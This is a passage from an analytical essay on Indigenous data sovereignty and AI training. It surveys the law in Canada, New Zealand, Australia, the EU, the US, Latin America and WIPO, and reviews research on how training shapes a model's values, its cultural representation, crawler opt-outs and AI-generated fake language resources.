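Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States all voted against UNDRIP in 2007. Each later endorsed it, but an endorsement does not change a country's statutes. Bolivia made UNDRIP national law within two months of the vote. British Columbia passed its own Declaration Act in 2019, and Canada's Parliament followed in 2021 with *An Act respecting the United Nations Declaration*, which requires the federal government to take all measures necessary to make Canadian law consistent with UNDRIP.

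BLG's *From mineral tenures to nuclear projects* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two 2025 rulings on what these Acts do. In *Gitxaala*, two First Nations challenged an online registry that let miners claim mineral rights automatically, before anyone consulted the affected nations. The B.C. Court of Appeal held that the province's Act gives UNDRIP "immediate legal effect" as a guide to interpreting provincial law, and declared the registry inconsistent with UNDRIP. But the court held that the Act creates no new substantive rights, and did not rule on the mining law's validity. The dissenting judge agreed about UNDRIP's status but thought resolving such inconsistencies was not the courts' job.

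In *Kebaowek*, the Federal Court found that Canada's nuclear regulator had erred by refusing to apply UNDRIP when it assessed consultation over a waste site. The judge described free, prior and informed consent as a right to a robust process and "not a veto". That reading is much weaker than the UN Expert Mechanism's, under which a people may refuse consent. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories appealed the decision.

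The mineral registry resembles scraping in that an automated system let outsiders take something before anyone had consulted the people concerned, but the government ran the registry. A company needs no permit to run a crawler, so a court has no government decision to review. The Supreme Court of Canada also held in *Haida Nation* (2004) that the duty to consult Indigenous peoples rests on the Crown (the state), not private companies.

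A First Nation would have a better case if a provincial archive licensed its recordings to an AI company, or if Parliament passed a copyright exception for AI training. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that ministers preparing a bill have no duty to consult, so the nation would probably have to challenge the exception after it passed. Even if it won, it might get only a declaration or another round of consultation.

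Copyright gives a nation more direct power over a company, but only for works in which the nation owns the copyright. Canada's Copyright Act has no exception specifically for text mining, so a developer would have to argue that training is "fair dealing" for a purpose such as research. A nation that owned the copyright in its dictionary could sue over copying in Canada, but not over the copying of an old story that has no recognised author.

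The British Columbia Act may not last. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the province's appeal in *Gitxaala*, CBA National reported in May (*Supreme Court to hear appeal on UNDRIP’s reach in domestic law*, 2026). The Conservatives then won a snap election in October after promising to repeal the Act. Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit warned the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, of "dire" consequences in the courts (Depner, *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson*, 2026). On 24 November Doerkson formally instructed his cabinet to repeal the Act, according to Fraser Valley News Network (*First Nations “Lawyering Up” as Repeal of DRIPA Moves Forward*, 2026). Repeal would remove the provincial basis for the *Gitxaala* ruling but leave the federal Act and the constitutional duty to consult in place.

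### The WIPO treaty and the stalled talks

In May 2024 the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and trademarks, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It deals only with patents. An applicant whose invention is based on a plant, animal or microbe must disclose the country the material came from. If the invention is based on associated traditional knowledge, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or community that provided it. An applicant who doesn't know the country or community must name the source, or declare that the source is also unknown. Patent offices don't have to check whether the disclosure is true.

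Suppose a company trains a model on published plant remedies, and the model suggests a drug. The company does not have to disclose the origin of the knowledge when it trains the model or when the model repeats a remedy to a customer. It may have to do so if it applies for a patent, but it might truthfully reply that it cannot tell which of thousands of texts the suggestion came from. Margo Bagley of Emory University made a similar point at an event in September 2026, saying that AI could speed up drug discovery from traditional medicine but make it harder to trace what knowledge holders contributed (WHO, 2026).

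The penalties are also weak. A country may not revoke a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless the applicant had fraudulent intent. The treaty also does not apply to patent applications filed before it takes effect in a country.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs 15 ratifications or accessions, and by July 2026 it had four, from Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru, according to Open AIR (2026), a research network on innovation in Africa. The United States firmly opposes it. Australia has signed it (WIPO, 2026), but signing alone does not require a country to apply the disclosure rule. Canada and New Zealand have not signed.

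A separate set of WIPO talks matters much more for training data, because it covers traditional knowledge generally and traditional cultural expressions, such as stories and songs. In March 2026 governments negotiated over who should benefit from protection, its purpose and scope, and which material would qualify. They agreed on no changes to the drafts, according to Namboodiri (2026) in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*. WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) confirms that the same drafts went forward to the next session.

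Governments have not agreed to the word "Peoples", so it remains in brackets in the drafts. The wording matters because a right held by a people differs from a benefit that a state gives to some of its citizens. WIPO records that some states are concerned that the proposed rules on beneficiaries could create an undue administrative burden and constitutional problems.

Governments also disagree about whether a treaty should apply retroactively. If it protected only material that became public after it took effect, it would leave out nearly everything in today's web archives. Any agreement might also lack legal force, since the Council of the European Union (2025) wants any instrument on the subject to be "non-binding".

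Indigenous representatives have little money to attend these talks. WIPO's voluntary fund for them paid for only two people in March. Open AIR reports that industrialised countries, led by the United States, oppose paying for Indigenous representatives directly from WIPO's budget. A long wait for a treaty is quite likely at the pace so far, though China's delegation said in March that nobody needed to wait another 25 years.

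#### Statements from UN bodies

The United Nations made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. A year later, two UN University researchers writing in the magazine *UN Chronicle* called for Indigenous peoples to have meaningful authority over how AI systems use their data, languages and knowledge. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park, 2026) describes the article as an opinion piece, so it is not a UN decision. Speakers at a September 2026 event that the World Health Organization helped to organise said communities should be partners in governing their medical knowledge, not just sources of it.

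None of these statements obliges a company to do anything. The UN human rights office attributes any gaps in protection from digital technology to "gaps in implementation rather than a lack of established obligations". This is true of governments, which have agreed to respect culture and self-determination, but too optimistic about training data, because no existing treaty requires a company to obtain a people's consent before copying a public page.

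### New Zealand

Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. The Māori text, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, guarantees Māori full authority over their *taonga*. In 1991 claimants from six iwi asked the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty by the Crown, to examine the government's treatment of Māori culture, knowledge, plants and animals. The claim is known by its number, Wai 262.

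In 2011, the Tribunal proposed a commission to protect traditional works. Under the proposal, people could object to derogatory public uses of these works, and commercial users would have to consult the works' guardians and in some cases obtain their consent. A company selling a model trained on such works would plausibly count as a commercial user. But the recommendations were not binding, and Parliament has not created the commission.

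New Zealand's Parliament has protected one traditional work. The Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014 requires certain commercial users of the haka "Ka Mate" to credit its composer, Te Rauparaha, as a chief of Ngāti Toa. The iwi can ask a court to declare that a user failed to give this credit, but it can't use the Act to forbid a performance or claim a royalty. An AI company could probably train on the haka without breaching the Act, though it might have to give credit if it published the words in an advertisement.

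The Treaty has more force against public bodies. During the Covid pandemic, a Māori health provider asked the Ministry of Health for the details of unvaccinated Māori so that it could reach them, and the Ministry refused. In *Te Pou Matakana* (2021), the High Court found that the Ministry had not properly considered the Treaty and told it to decide again. The same reasoning could help Māori challenge a ministry that handed their data to an AI developer, but not a company such as OpenAI, which exercises no public power.

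The New Zealand Human Rights Commission argues in *AI and Digital Technologies* (August 2026) that the government must engage with Māori over AI and should treat Māori data sovereignty as a foundation of national policy. It calls for a national strategy and a risk assessment system that covers both companies and public agencies. It also proposes collective complaints procedures, which would let a group complain about harm to its members without finding one person to represent them all.

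The Commission cannot make its recommendations binding. The government's AI strategy, published in July 2025, favours light regulation and relies on existing laws. Ministers have also proposed removing or amending references to the Treaty in legislation, which the Commission addressed in its *Submission on the Proposed Removal and Amendment of Te Tiriti o Waitangi* (July 2026). Narrower Treaty clauses would leave Māori with fewer grounds to challenge an agency's use of their data. For now, Māori who want to set conditions on a private developer need a copyright, a contract or, like Te Hiku Media, control of the recordings.

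### Australia

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining. Artists, publishers and First Nations groups objected, and in October Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception, so a developer that copies protected works in Australia for training will generally need a licence.

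This helps Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander authors, but it gives them little protection against companies that train AI overseas. Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, so a developer can copy an Australian novel on servers in a country with looser rules. The government's AI policy does not prevent this. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australian Human Rights Assessment 2026 Fact Sheets* (2026) describes the AI governance guidelines released in 2025 as voluntary.

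Under Australian law, an Indigenous community may be able to act against the copying of an artwork even if it does not own the copyright. The Ganalbingu artist John Bulun Bulun painted a waterhole sacred to his people, and a textile company printed the design on fabric without permission. In 1998 the Federal Court held that his clan did not own the copyright, but that he owed the clan a duty to protect the sacred knowledge in the painting. If he had refused to act against the copying, the clan might have been able to sue for itself.

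The ruling would help protect a recent painting by a known artist if it were copied in Australia, but it gives a community little help with an unattributed story or a work whose copyright has ended. In its 2023 cultural policy, the government promised a separate law on First Nations knowledge and cultural expressions, but it had not passed one by late 2026. That law could add more protection than the rejection of the mining exception did, because it would not have to depend on a named author.

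### The European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows universities and cultural institutions to mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders cannot opt out. Rights holders may reserve their works against mining by anyone else, including companies, but a reservation for works online must be machine-readable.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they train them, to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary requires large companies to list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A small Saami website would probably not make that list, so its owner might never learn that a company had used it.

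A Saami publisher in Sweden or Finland can therefore reserve its own books and articles, which is a clearer right than publishers have in most countries. The Saami as a people can't reserve a *yoik*, a traditional Saami song, if its copyright has expired or a museum owns the rights to the recording. The directive gives the choice to rights holders and does not mention Indigenous peoples.

Courts have also begun to consider whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month, the English High Court ruled that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy. If other courts follow the Munich decision, the copyright owner of a memorised text will have a claim over the model as well as over the original copying.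 Nobody could make that claim for a story in the public domain, because it has no copyright owner.

### The United States

#### Fair use

US law has no text-mining opt-out, and developers rely on fair use. Two days after the fair-use ruling in the authors' case against Anthropic, another judge in San Francisco ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, but mainly because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In February 2025, a Delaware court had rejected fair use for a company that copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

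A tribe would therefore have its best copyright case if a developer used a dictionary or course that the tribe owns and sells to build a competing product. The tribe would need evidence of lost sales or licensing income, and it would normally have to register the work with the US Copyright Office before suing. A tribe that publishes its dictionary free for learners would find it harder to prove lost sales, although the copying might harm it just as much.

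#### Tribal law

Native nations make their own laws, including the research codes of the Navajo and the Ho-Chunk, but they have limited power over people who are not members. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally cannot regulate non-members on land that non-members own within a reservation. Under the Court's two exceptions, a tribe may regulate non-members who enter contracts or other consensual dealings with it or its members, and it may regulate conduct that threatens its political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

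A developer that signs a tribal research agreement fits the first exception well, especially if it works on the reservation and accepts the tribal court's authority in writing. A company in California that copies a page from a server in Virginia has neither signed an agreement nor entered the reservation. Its lawyers could cite *Jackson v. Payday Financial* (2014), in which a federal appeals court refused to let a tribal court hear claims involving borrowers who took out loans online without entering the reservation.

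The tribe could make a serious argument that taking sacred knowledge threatens its welfare, but courts have interpreted this exception narrowly and usually look for conduct on the reservation. Even if a nation claims worldwide authority in its research code, a federal court is unlikely to enforce the code against a crawler's operator.

Federal law requires tribal consent for some museum research. Under rules that took effect in 2024, institutions covered by the law on returning Native remains and sacred objects must obtain free, prior and informed consent before allowing research on those remains or objects. The rules don't cover every recording or story about a tribe, but they show that US regulators can require such consent and expect institutions to comply.

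### Latin America

Colombia, Peru and most of their neighbours have ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, a binding treaty that requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures affecting them. None of the four English-speaking countries that voted against UNDRIP has ratified the convention.

Colombia's Law 1381 of 2010 recognises native languages as part of the country's cultural heritage and requires the state to protect and promote them. Speakers can use it to demand services or support in their language, but it doesn't let them grant or refuse a licence when a foreign company trains a machine translation system on that language.

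Panama's Law 20 of 2000 is closer to what the data sovereignty movement wants. Indigenous congresses and traditional authorities can register collective rights in designs, music and other traditional expressions, and those rights do not expire. The Guna people have used the law to protect the *mola*, a textile panel. A people that registered a song would have a reasonable argument against a product sold in Panama that used it, but they would have trouble using the registration to stop AI training in Texas.

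Peru's Law 27811 of 2002 requires companies to get prior informed consent from Indigenous peoples' representative organisations before using their knowledge of plants and animals. If the knowledge became public within the previous 20 years, a company that sells products developed from it must pay a share of its sales into an Indigenous development fund. The law would be a useful model for AI because publishing knowledge, even without authorisation, does not immediately make it free for commercial use. However, the law does not cover stories or songs, and someone would still have to show that a model or its products were developed from the protected knowledge.

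### A recording from 1925

Suppose a record company released a disc in 1925 of a man singing a ceremonial song. His people have sung it for centuries, and nobody knows who composed it. US copyright in the recording expired at the end of 2025, and the traditional song has no copyright. A university puts the recording online without conditions, and an AI company copies it to train a music generator. His people's legal options depend on where they live.

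| Where the people live | What they could try | Likely result against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | UNDRIP Acts and the duty to consult | None, though they might challenge a government archive |
| New Zealand | Treaty of Waitangi duties | None, though they might challenge a public agency |
| Australia | The clan's interest in an artist's copyright | Fails, because no copyright remains |
| European Union | An opt-out from text mining | No remaining copyright to reserve |
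| United States | Tribal law | Fails unless the company dealt with the tribe or acted on its land |
| Panama | A registered collective right | Possible against sales in Panama |

The people would have more control over material they create now. If their elders transcribe and translate the words, the translation will normally have a new copyright, which the elders could arrange for the nation to own. A developer that wants matched audio and text would then need permission, or an exception such as fair use, to copy the translation. The people could also offer a cleaner copy of the recording under a contract that forbids training. But neither step would stop a company from using the university's file, and a music generator may not need the words.

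If the university had required users to accept terms before downloading, it could sue a user who broke them, but usually not someone who later found the file on another site. In practice, the people's legal protection against AI training therefore ends when an unrestricted copy reaches the public web.

### Would a new right burden research and speech?

The obvious reform is a collective right that does not expire. Opponents can argue that the historians Michael Brown worried about, a journalist investigating a tribal council, or a student building a language tool would all have to work out which people held the right and who could speak for them. Many would give up, even when the people would have agreed. Large AI companies could afford the lawyers, but universities and small developers could not, so the right might leave the biggest companies with less competition.

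A permanent right would also raise constitutional objections in the United States. Congress may grant copyright only for "limited Times", so it would have to base such a right on another power, such as its authority over relations with Indian tribes. A law that stopped people from retelling a story would restrict speech directly, and a court would probably strike it down.

Advocates can reply that material in the public domain does not have to stay there. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld a law that restored copyright to foreign works that had been free to use in the United States, partly because copyright does not cover facts or ideas and allows fair use. A right for Indigenous peoples would need similar limits.

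Legislators could create a narrow training right that covers only sacred or restricted material that a people has registered, and only copying for models that a company sells or releases to the public. The right would not restrict quotation, criticism or history. Developers would use a public register to find out whom to ask for consent, and an independent body, much like the commission proposed in Wai 262, could settle disputes over who may register a song.

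The EU's exemption for text and data mining for scientific research is a sensible starting point, but a company could fund a university to train a model on restricted songs and then build a product from the published weights. A research exemption should therefore end when someone releases the model or uses it commercially.

Even with these limits, the right would require developers to search the register and remove matches, as they already do for test questions. This extra work alone is a poor reason to leave a people with no legal claim over its sacred songs.

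## What consent and refusal do to the values a model represents

If a people keeps its recordings out of training data, users will still ask the model about that people's history, language and beliefs, and the model will answer from whatever else it has learned. A refusal can therefore change how the model represents a people, as well as who controls their data.

### Where a model's facts and values come from

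Pretraining supplies most of a model's facts and associations. If the elder's winter story is in the training data, the model can learn its plot, and it will also associate her people with whatever else is written about them there. Later tuning mostly affects how the model uses this knowledge. Developers collect or write example answers, often following written guidelines on tone, which requests to refuse, and which aims come first. Depending on the tuning, the model might retell the story, introduce it as a quaint myth, or explain that the people tell it only in winter.

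Earlier tests asked finished models survey questions and compared their answers with those of different groups of people. These tests could show that a model agreed more with one group than another, but not which stage of training was responsible. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 separate the effects of the stages.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four pretrained models and repeatedly tested them on 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. The first stage of tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, had the largest effect. When the team tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of the increase came in the first 9 per cent of training steps. With Alpaca, a different set of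 examples, neutral answers barely increased, but support for immigration rose by 15 points.

The team thinks WildChat made the models more neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give cautious answers. A model can therefore pick up its stance from another company's older product without anyone choosing that stance.

Preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually had less effect. In common data sets, both answers in a pair express much the same values. But one of the three methods raised support on climate change by 27 points. Preference tuning could also reshape a model's stances when the team built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values.

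Pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues did not study, also affects values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models, which score possible answers during tuning. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, and ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", lower. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference. When the team trained its own reward models on identical preference data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

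This should concern peoples whose rules emphasise duties to relatives and land, because tuning may not fully remove a tendency that began in pretraining. However, the experiment ranked single words, so its result may not hold when a model answers a question about a land dispute. Gemma and Llama also differ in more than their training data, so the experiment can't show which documents caused the difference.

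#### What happens to minority views

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens when tuning examples contain more of one group's opinions than another's. They took US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as supporters of the two main parties, disagreed. From these they built 11 sets of examples, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 percentage points. They tuned three models on these sets using five combinations of methods.

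Every combination exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the examples covered, so a group with a minority of the examples got an even smaller share of the model's answers. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The imbalance also affected questions the examples did not cover, though less strongly.

None of the groups were Indigenous peoples, and a majority answer hides disagreement within a group. But the result suggests that a few examples from a small people could have even less influence than their number implies. Even if tuning examples matched the world's population, a people with 5,000 members would supply fewer than one in a million. Its values will noticeably affect a general model only if the developer deliberately includes them in the tuning examples or guidelines.

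A developer can correct an imbalance later. In the same study, training the models again to imitate balanced examples removed a preference from every version tested, but a common form of preference tuning left most of it in place. Preferences also passed to smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, even when the training examples included no explicit opinion questions. A people that persuades a developer to correct its model should therefore also ask about smaller models trained on the uncorrected version's answers.

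### How well models represent particular peoples

Much of the evidence on smaller cultures comes from tests of stereotypes or general cultural knowledge. *LIBRA* (2025) built more than 160,000 test cases from New Zealand media to measure bias and knowledge of local vocabulary, including Māori words. Llama-3, one of the models tested, showed some bias but handled local terms comparatively well. Because the cases come from the media, the test mainly measures how closely a model matches the way New Zealand journalists use Māori words and describe people, and Māori might want a different standard.

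*IndoBias* (2026) analyses stereotypes about 336 demographic groups in Indonesia and finds that the direction of a stereotype can change with the language of the question. It also warns that hundreds of smaller communities, including some in Papua and Indonesian Borneo, are invisible. Stereotype tests can easily miss this problem, because a model that has learned nothing about a people has no stereotypes about them to repeat.

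Fluency is a poor guide to cultural knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. Most models severely lacked cultural knowledge in English, and they did not do significantly worse on it in Igbo. Switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse and less suited to the situation. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, showed better cultural knowledge in Igbo.

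This suggests that a developer could make a model write an Indigenous language well without much improving its knowledge of the people who speak that language. The Igbo study also found that multiple-choice tests can make pattern-matching look like understanding, and recommends basing evaluation on communities' own knowledge. Igbo has tens of millions of speakers, so models may well do worse on a people of a few thousand.

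#### Educators in Hawaiʻi

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu in March 2025. All but one had used AI, and about 40 per cent had used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture. Half had encountered biased output when using AI for education.

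The researchers showed them a maths problem about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and AI-generated images. The researchers identified five kinds of misrepresentation from the discussions. They did not test the causes, so the last column of the table is only an estimate.

| Problem | Example from the workshops | Would more Hawaiian material help? |
|---|---|---|
| False content | ChatGPT confused two traditional stories about Māui | Probably |
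| Shallow content | Pineapples, which recall colonial plantations, instead of taro | Partly, because a model can know about taro and still choose pineapples |
| Western viewpoint | History from the US government's side, without Queen Liliʻuokalani's | Partly, because tuning also affects emphasis |
| Lack of diversity | Classroom images in which every child looked Polynesian | Only if it showed today's mixed classrooms |
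| A culture stuck in the past | A traditional fishing method shown as an old line drawing | Yes, if the material was recent |

This is a small study of teachers in one place, using models that are now old, and it can't show how often these errors occur. It is mainly useful for details that an outside tester would miss, and that even some of the teachers missed. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that the AI had drawn wrongly, and some saw nothing biased in the pineapple problem. A Native Hawaiian participant said that many new teachers from the mainland would use the faulty image without questioning it. A developer that recruits "local" reviewers without asking about their cultural knowledge could therefore approve the same mistakes.

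### The dilemma of inclusion and refusal

These errors give communities a reason to contribute better material, but the history of scraping gives them a reason to refuse. The dilemma runs as follows:

1. General models will answer questions about a people whether or not it contributes.
2. If it withholds its own material, those answers will depend on missionaries, ethnographers, officials and machine-written text.
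3. Those sources often misrepresent the people.
4. If it contributes its material, the answers will improve.
5. Once it has contributed, it can no longer control how others use the material.
6. So it must accept either misrepresentation or a loss of control.

Models tend to answer even when they lack knowledge of a language, as the invented Cree words discussed below show. But this is partly a result of tuning, and a developer could train a model to indicate when it lacks that knowledge.

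The claim about outside sources is too broad, because Indigenous journalists, scholars and novelists also publish, and some will gladly license their work. Outside sources also vary in quality. An ethnographer's transcript may be the best surviving record of a ceremony, while a page of crime figures teaches a model almost nothing about the people counted.

Contributing data is much less certain to improve a model's answers. More data clearly helped Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser, but a transcript can be checked against a correct version. A fair account of a people's history or values is harder to learn and to test. A community loses far less control if it runs its own model or keeps its texts in a searchable store.

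### What opt-outs do to coverage

Developers sometimes argue that respecting refusals would make their models worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training one model on a set of educational web pages and another on the same set without sites that had blocked AI crawlers. Removing those sites cut the number of tokens in the set by 8 per cent. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens.

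| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

These differences are too small to matter. Medicine was the main exception. The team took a model that had seen 1.7 trillion tokens and added blocked medical sites back late in its training, which raised its score on one set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Large developers therefore have little basis for claiming that they need to ignore website refusals, although the team did not test whether the result holds for much larger models.

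The experiment is less reassuring for small Indigenous peoples. Its general tests contain few questions about any one people's history, so a model could lose nearly all of that history without scoring lower. The medical result is probably a better comparison, because Indigenous knowledge is also specialised and may be concentrated on a few sites.

Fan and colleagues also found that removing a site does not remove everything taken from it. Before filtering, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with New York Times articles. Afterwards, 0.267 per cent still did, often because other sites had republished the text. The newspaper's refusal reduced the share by only about a quarter. If a community blocks crawlers from its own site, copies of a story elsewhere can remain in the training data without the community's own explanation of it.

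Evidence on small languages is thinner. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that honouring opt-outs in the multilingual data for Apertus mainly removed text in widely used European languages. Opt-outs have therefore done little harm to small-language coverage so far, perhaps because few small websites use them. But coverage could fall quickly for a language with little text online. If one archive holds 60 per cent of a language's web pages, its refusal removes that share of the coverage, even if the global total barely changes.

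Restricted permission can have the same effect as refusal. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues left out collections licensed only for non-commercial use or research. A community that shares recordings on those terms, hoping to help its language without helping companies, may find that a developer that respects licences uses none of the recordings. The developer is right to follow the licence, but it should also ask whether the community would agree to separate terms.

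### Fake dictionaries and machine-written Wikipedias

Refusal is riskier because poor machine-written text can replace what speakers withhold. Online sellers have offered books for learners of Plains Cree, Anishinaabemowin, Abenaki and other languages. These books contain false words and appear to be AI-generated.

For a 2024 technical report, *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, the linguist Antti Arppe examined sample pages from one Plains Cree series. Of the eight verbs he checked, he found five entirely wrong, two loosely related to the correct meaning and one largely acceptable. Three of seven nouns were entirely wrong. The series translated *amisk* ("beaver") as "time" and *mîcisow* ("someone is having a meal") as "get". Many of the strings were real Cree words or close to them, so they could easily convince a beginner.

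Arppe at first feared that somebody had scraped his group's own dictionary. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar results. It gave *mīcisow* as "to eat" in one list and "good" in another, though newer models may do better. The similarity makes AI authorship likely but doesn't prove it. The test also suggests that someone could produce such a book cheaply, without access to a real dictionary.

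The books are also passed off as the work of Indigenous teachers. In *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, APTN News reports that it could find no record of an instructor with the supposed author's name, and that the book number was invented. Amazon withdrew the title after APTN asked about it. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, the language coordinator Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic describes author profiles whose name and community change to suit the language. The Abenaki books contained words that aren't Abenaki, according to Smithsonian Magazine. By March 2026, CBC News was also reporting AI-generated elders' teachings and histories online.

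Wikipedia is a more direct route back into training data, because developers widely train models on it. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Even 40 per cent is alarming for a language with little other text online.

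A model that has learned a language badly produces fluent-looking text, and someone posts it. A crawler copies the page, and the language filter accepts it because the words look right. The next model then learns the mistakes as examples of the language. The machine translations and faulty books are well documented, but none of these reports traces a particular false word from a book or article into a later model. The faulty text harms learners whether or not a later model learns from it.

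If a language has 1,000 web pages written by speakers and 500 written by machines, a third of the pages are machine-written. If the community withdraws 600 of its pages, that share rises to 56 per cent, although there are no more machine-written pages or false sentences than before.

The community has no obligation to hand over its pages to dilute the errors. The developer chose to train on the machine-written pages, and it can pay speakers to check a sample and remove the bad sources. If too little reliable text remains, the developer should leave the language out and tune the model to say that it can't write in that language. This would do less harm than confidently imitating the language, especially to a learner who has no fluent relative to ask.

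### Ways out of the dilemma

Many communities do not want a general model to represent them, and for them a model that generates little about their ceremonies is a success. Indigenous organisations turned down machine translation for an Algonquian language, for example. One educator in Hawaiʻi teaches students that AI is "a resource but not the only resource", and participants stressed speaking to elders and learning stories orally.

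A people that never wanted a model to represent it loses nothing it wanted by withholding the data needed to represent it well. But a bad representation can still harm it. A child in another country who asks a chatbot about the people will not know that they would have preferred no answer. Refusing to share data therefore needs to come with a demand about how the model behaves.

#### Knowing about a value and acting on it

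Training a model on more data about a people's values does not make it act on them. A model could be trained on everything written about *kaitiakitanga*, define it perfectly, and still recite a restricted story to a user who asks. To prevent that, the developer would have to tune the model on examples in which it declines such requests, and Māori would need a say in writing those examples.

Text in a people's language does not always express their values. Participants in the Hawaiʻi study mentioned Hawaiian-language newspapers that disparage Hawaiian culture, including one that called surfing bad. A crawler set up to gather authentic Hawaiian text would collect these too. Members of a community also disagree with one another, and a model tuned to express "the Hawaiian view" would leave out those disagreements.

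Pretraining data still matters, since Christian and colleagues found that some of its influence lasts through tuning. But a people that cares mainly about how a model treats its knowledge would do better to ask for a role in writing the guidelines and tuning examples than to offer its whole archive.

#### One voice for many dialects

Contributing data can also harm a language's less-recorded dialects. A developer usually trains on the dialect with the most recordings, and learners may come to treat the model's version as correct. The University of Waikato built its own Māori voice because Te Hiku's had a northern accent. The opinion experiments did not test whether models exaggerate majority dialects as they do majority opinions. If models do, an archive that looks balanced could still produce a model that favors the majority dialect.

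A smaller community therefore has good reason to refuse if a developer plans to have the model produce only one standard form of the language. The community could instead make consent depend on labels for each dialect and on tests by speakers from each region. If the developer can't support a dialect well, the model should at least show users which form of the language it is using.

#### Deferring to community sources

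The most promising approach is to teach a model when to consult or recommend a community's own sources. The model could refer a user who asks about a sacred story to the community's cultural centre, and look up ordinary vocabulary in a dictionary the community has approved. The developer needs to know which subjects require this, but not the restricted story itself. A community could therefore influence the model's behaviour without contributing the knowledge it wants to protect.

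The tuning experiments suggest that this is feasible, since examples can quickly change how a model responds. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes a related system for tests in Hawaiʻi's Hawaiian-medium schools. Its language models work from documents the team supplies, in a closed setting intended to protect the community's ownership of the assessment data. A general chatbot would be much harder to manage, because a school assessment has a limited set of documents and a known group of users.

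The educators on Oʻahu proposed a tool that would show who wrote a source and who that person's teacher was. They explained that a proverb or traditional story may have several valid interpretations, which people judge partly by the teacher's lineage. An ordinary citation can't show that lineage. But Zhao and colleagues point out that someone would have to build and maintain the collection, and the workshops did not agree on who should govern it. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. Some participants also feared that their teaching materials could be misused if they were put online.

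A model can also defer too much. If it discussed French history freely but answered every question about Hawaiian history with only a link to another source, it would make Hawaiians less visible, and most users would not follow the link. Developers should limit referrals to restricted knowledge, disputed interpretations and languages the model handles badly. A model can answer directly from published histories by Hawaiian scholars, used with their permission.

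### Four possible outcomes

Developers can include material in training data without permission, and can also leave out material that a community would gladly have shared.

| | Consent given | No consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Material included** | The people can set conditions and test the result. Te Hiku's recogniser is good evidence for speech, but there is little evidence for general models. | The model may become useful, but the people can't set terms. Whisper learned some Māori this way and still transcribed it poorly. |
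| **Material left out** | A willing people gets no benefit. Language filters and restrictive licences can both cause this, but the effect on representation is largely unmeasured. | The people keeps its material out, but outside accounts remain. Opt-outs barely affect general test scores, which say little about how a model represents one people. |

Including a people's material with its consent is the best outcome when the people wants the tool and can enforce its conditions. When it can't enforce them, leaving the material out is usually safer, because the people can still agree later. Including the material without consent might occasionally produce more accurate answers than leaving it out, but that would be a weak excuse, since the developer could have asked for permission or for help with the model's guidelines.

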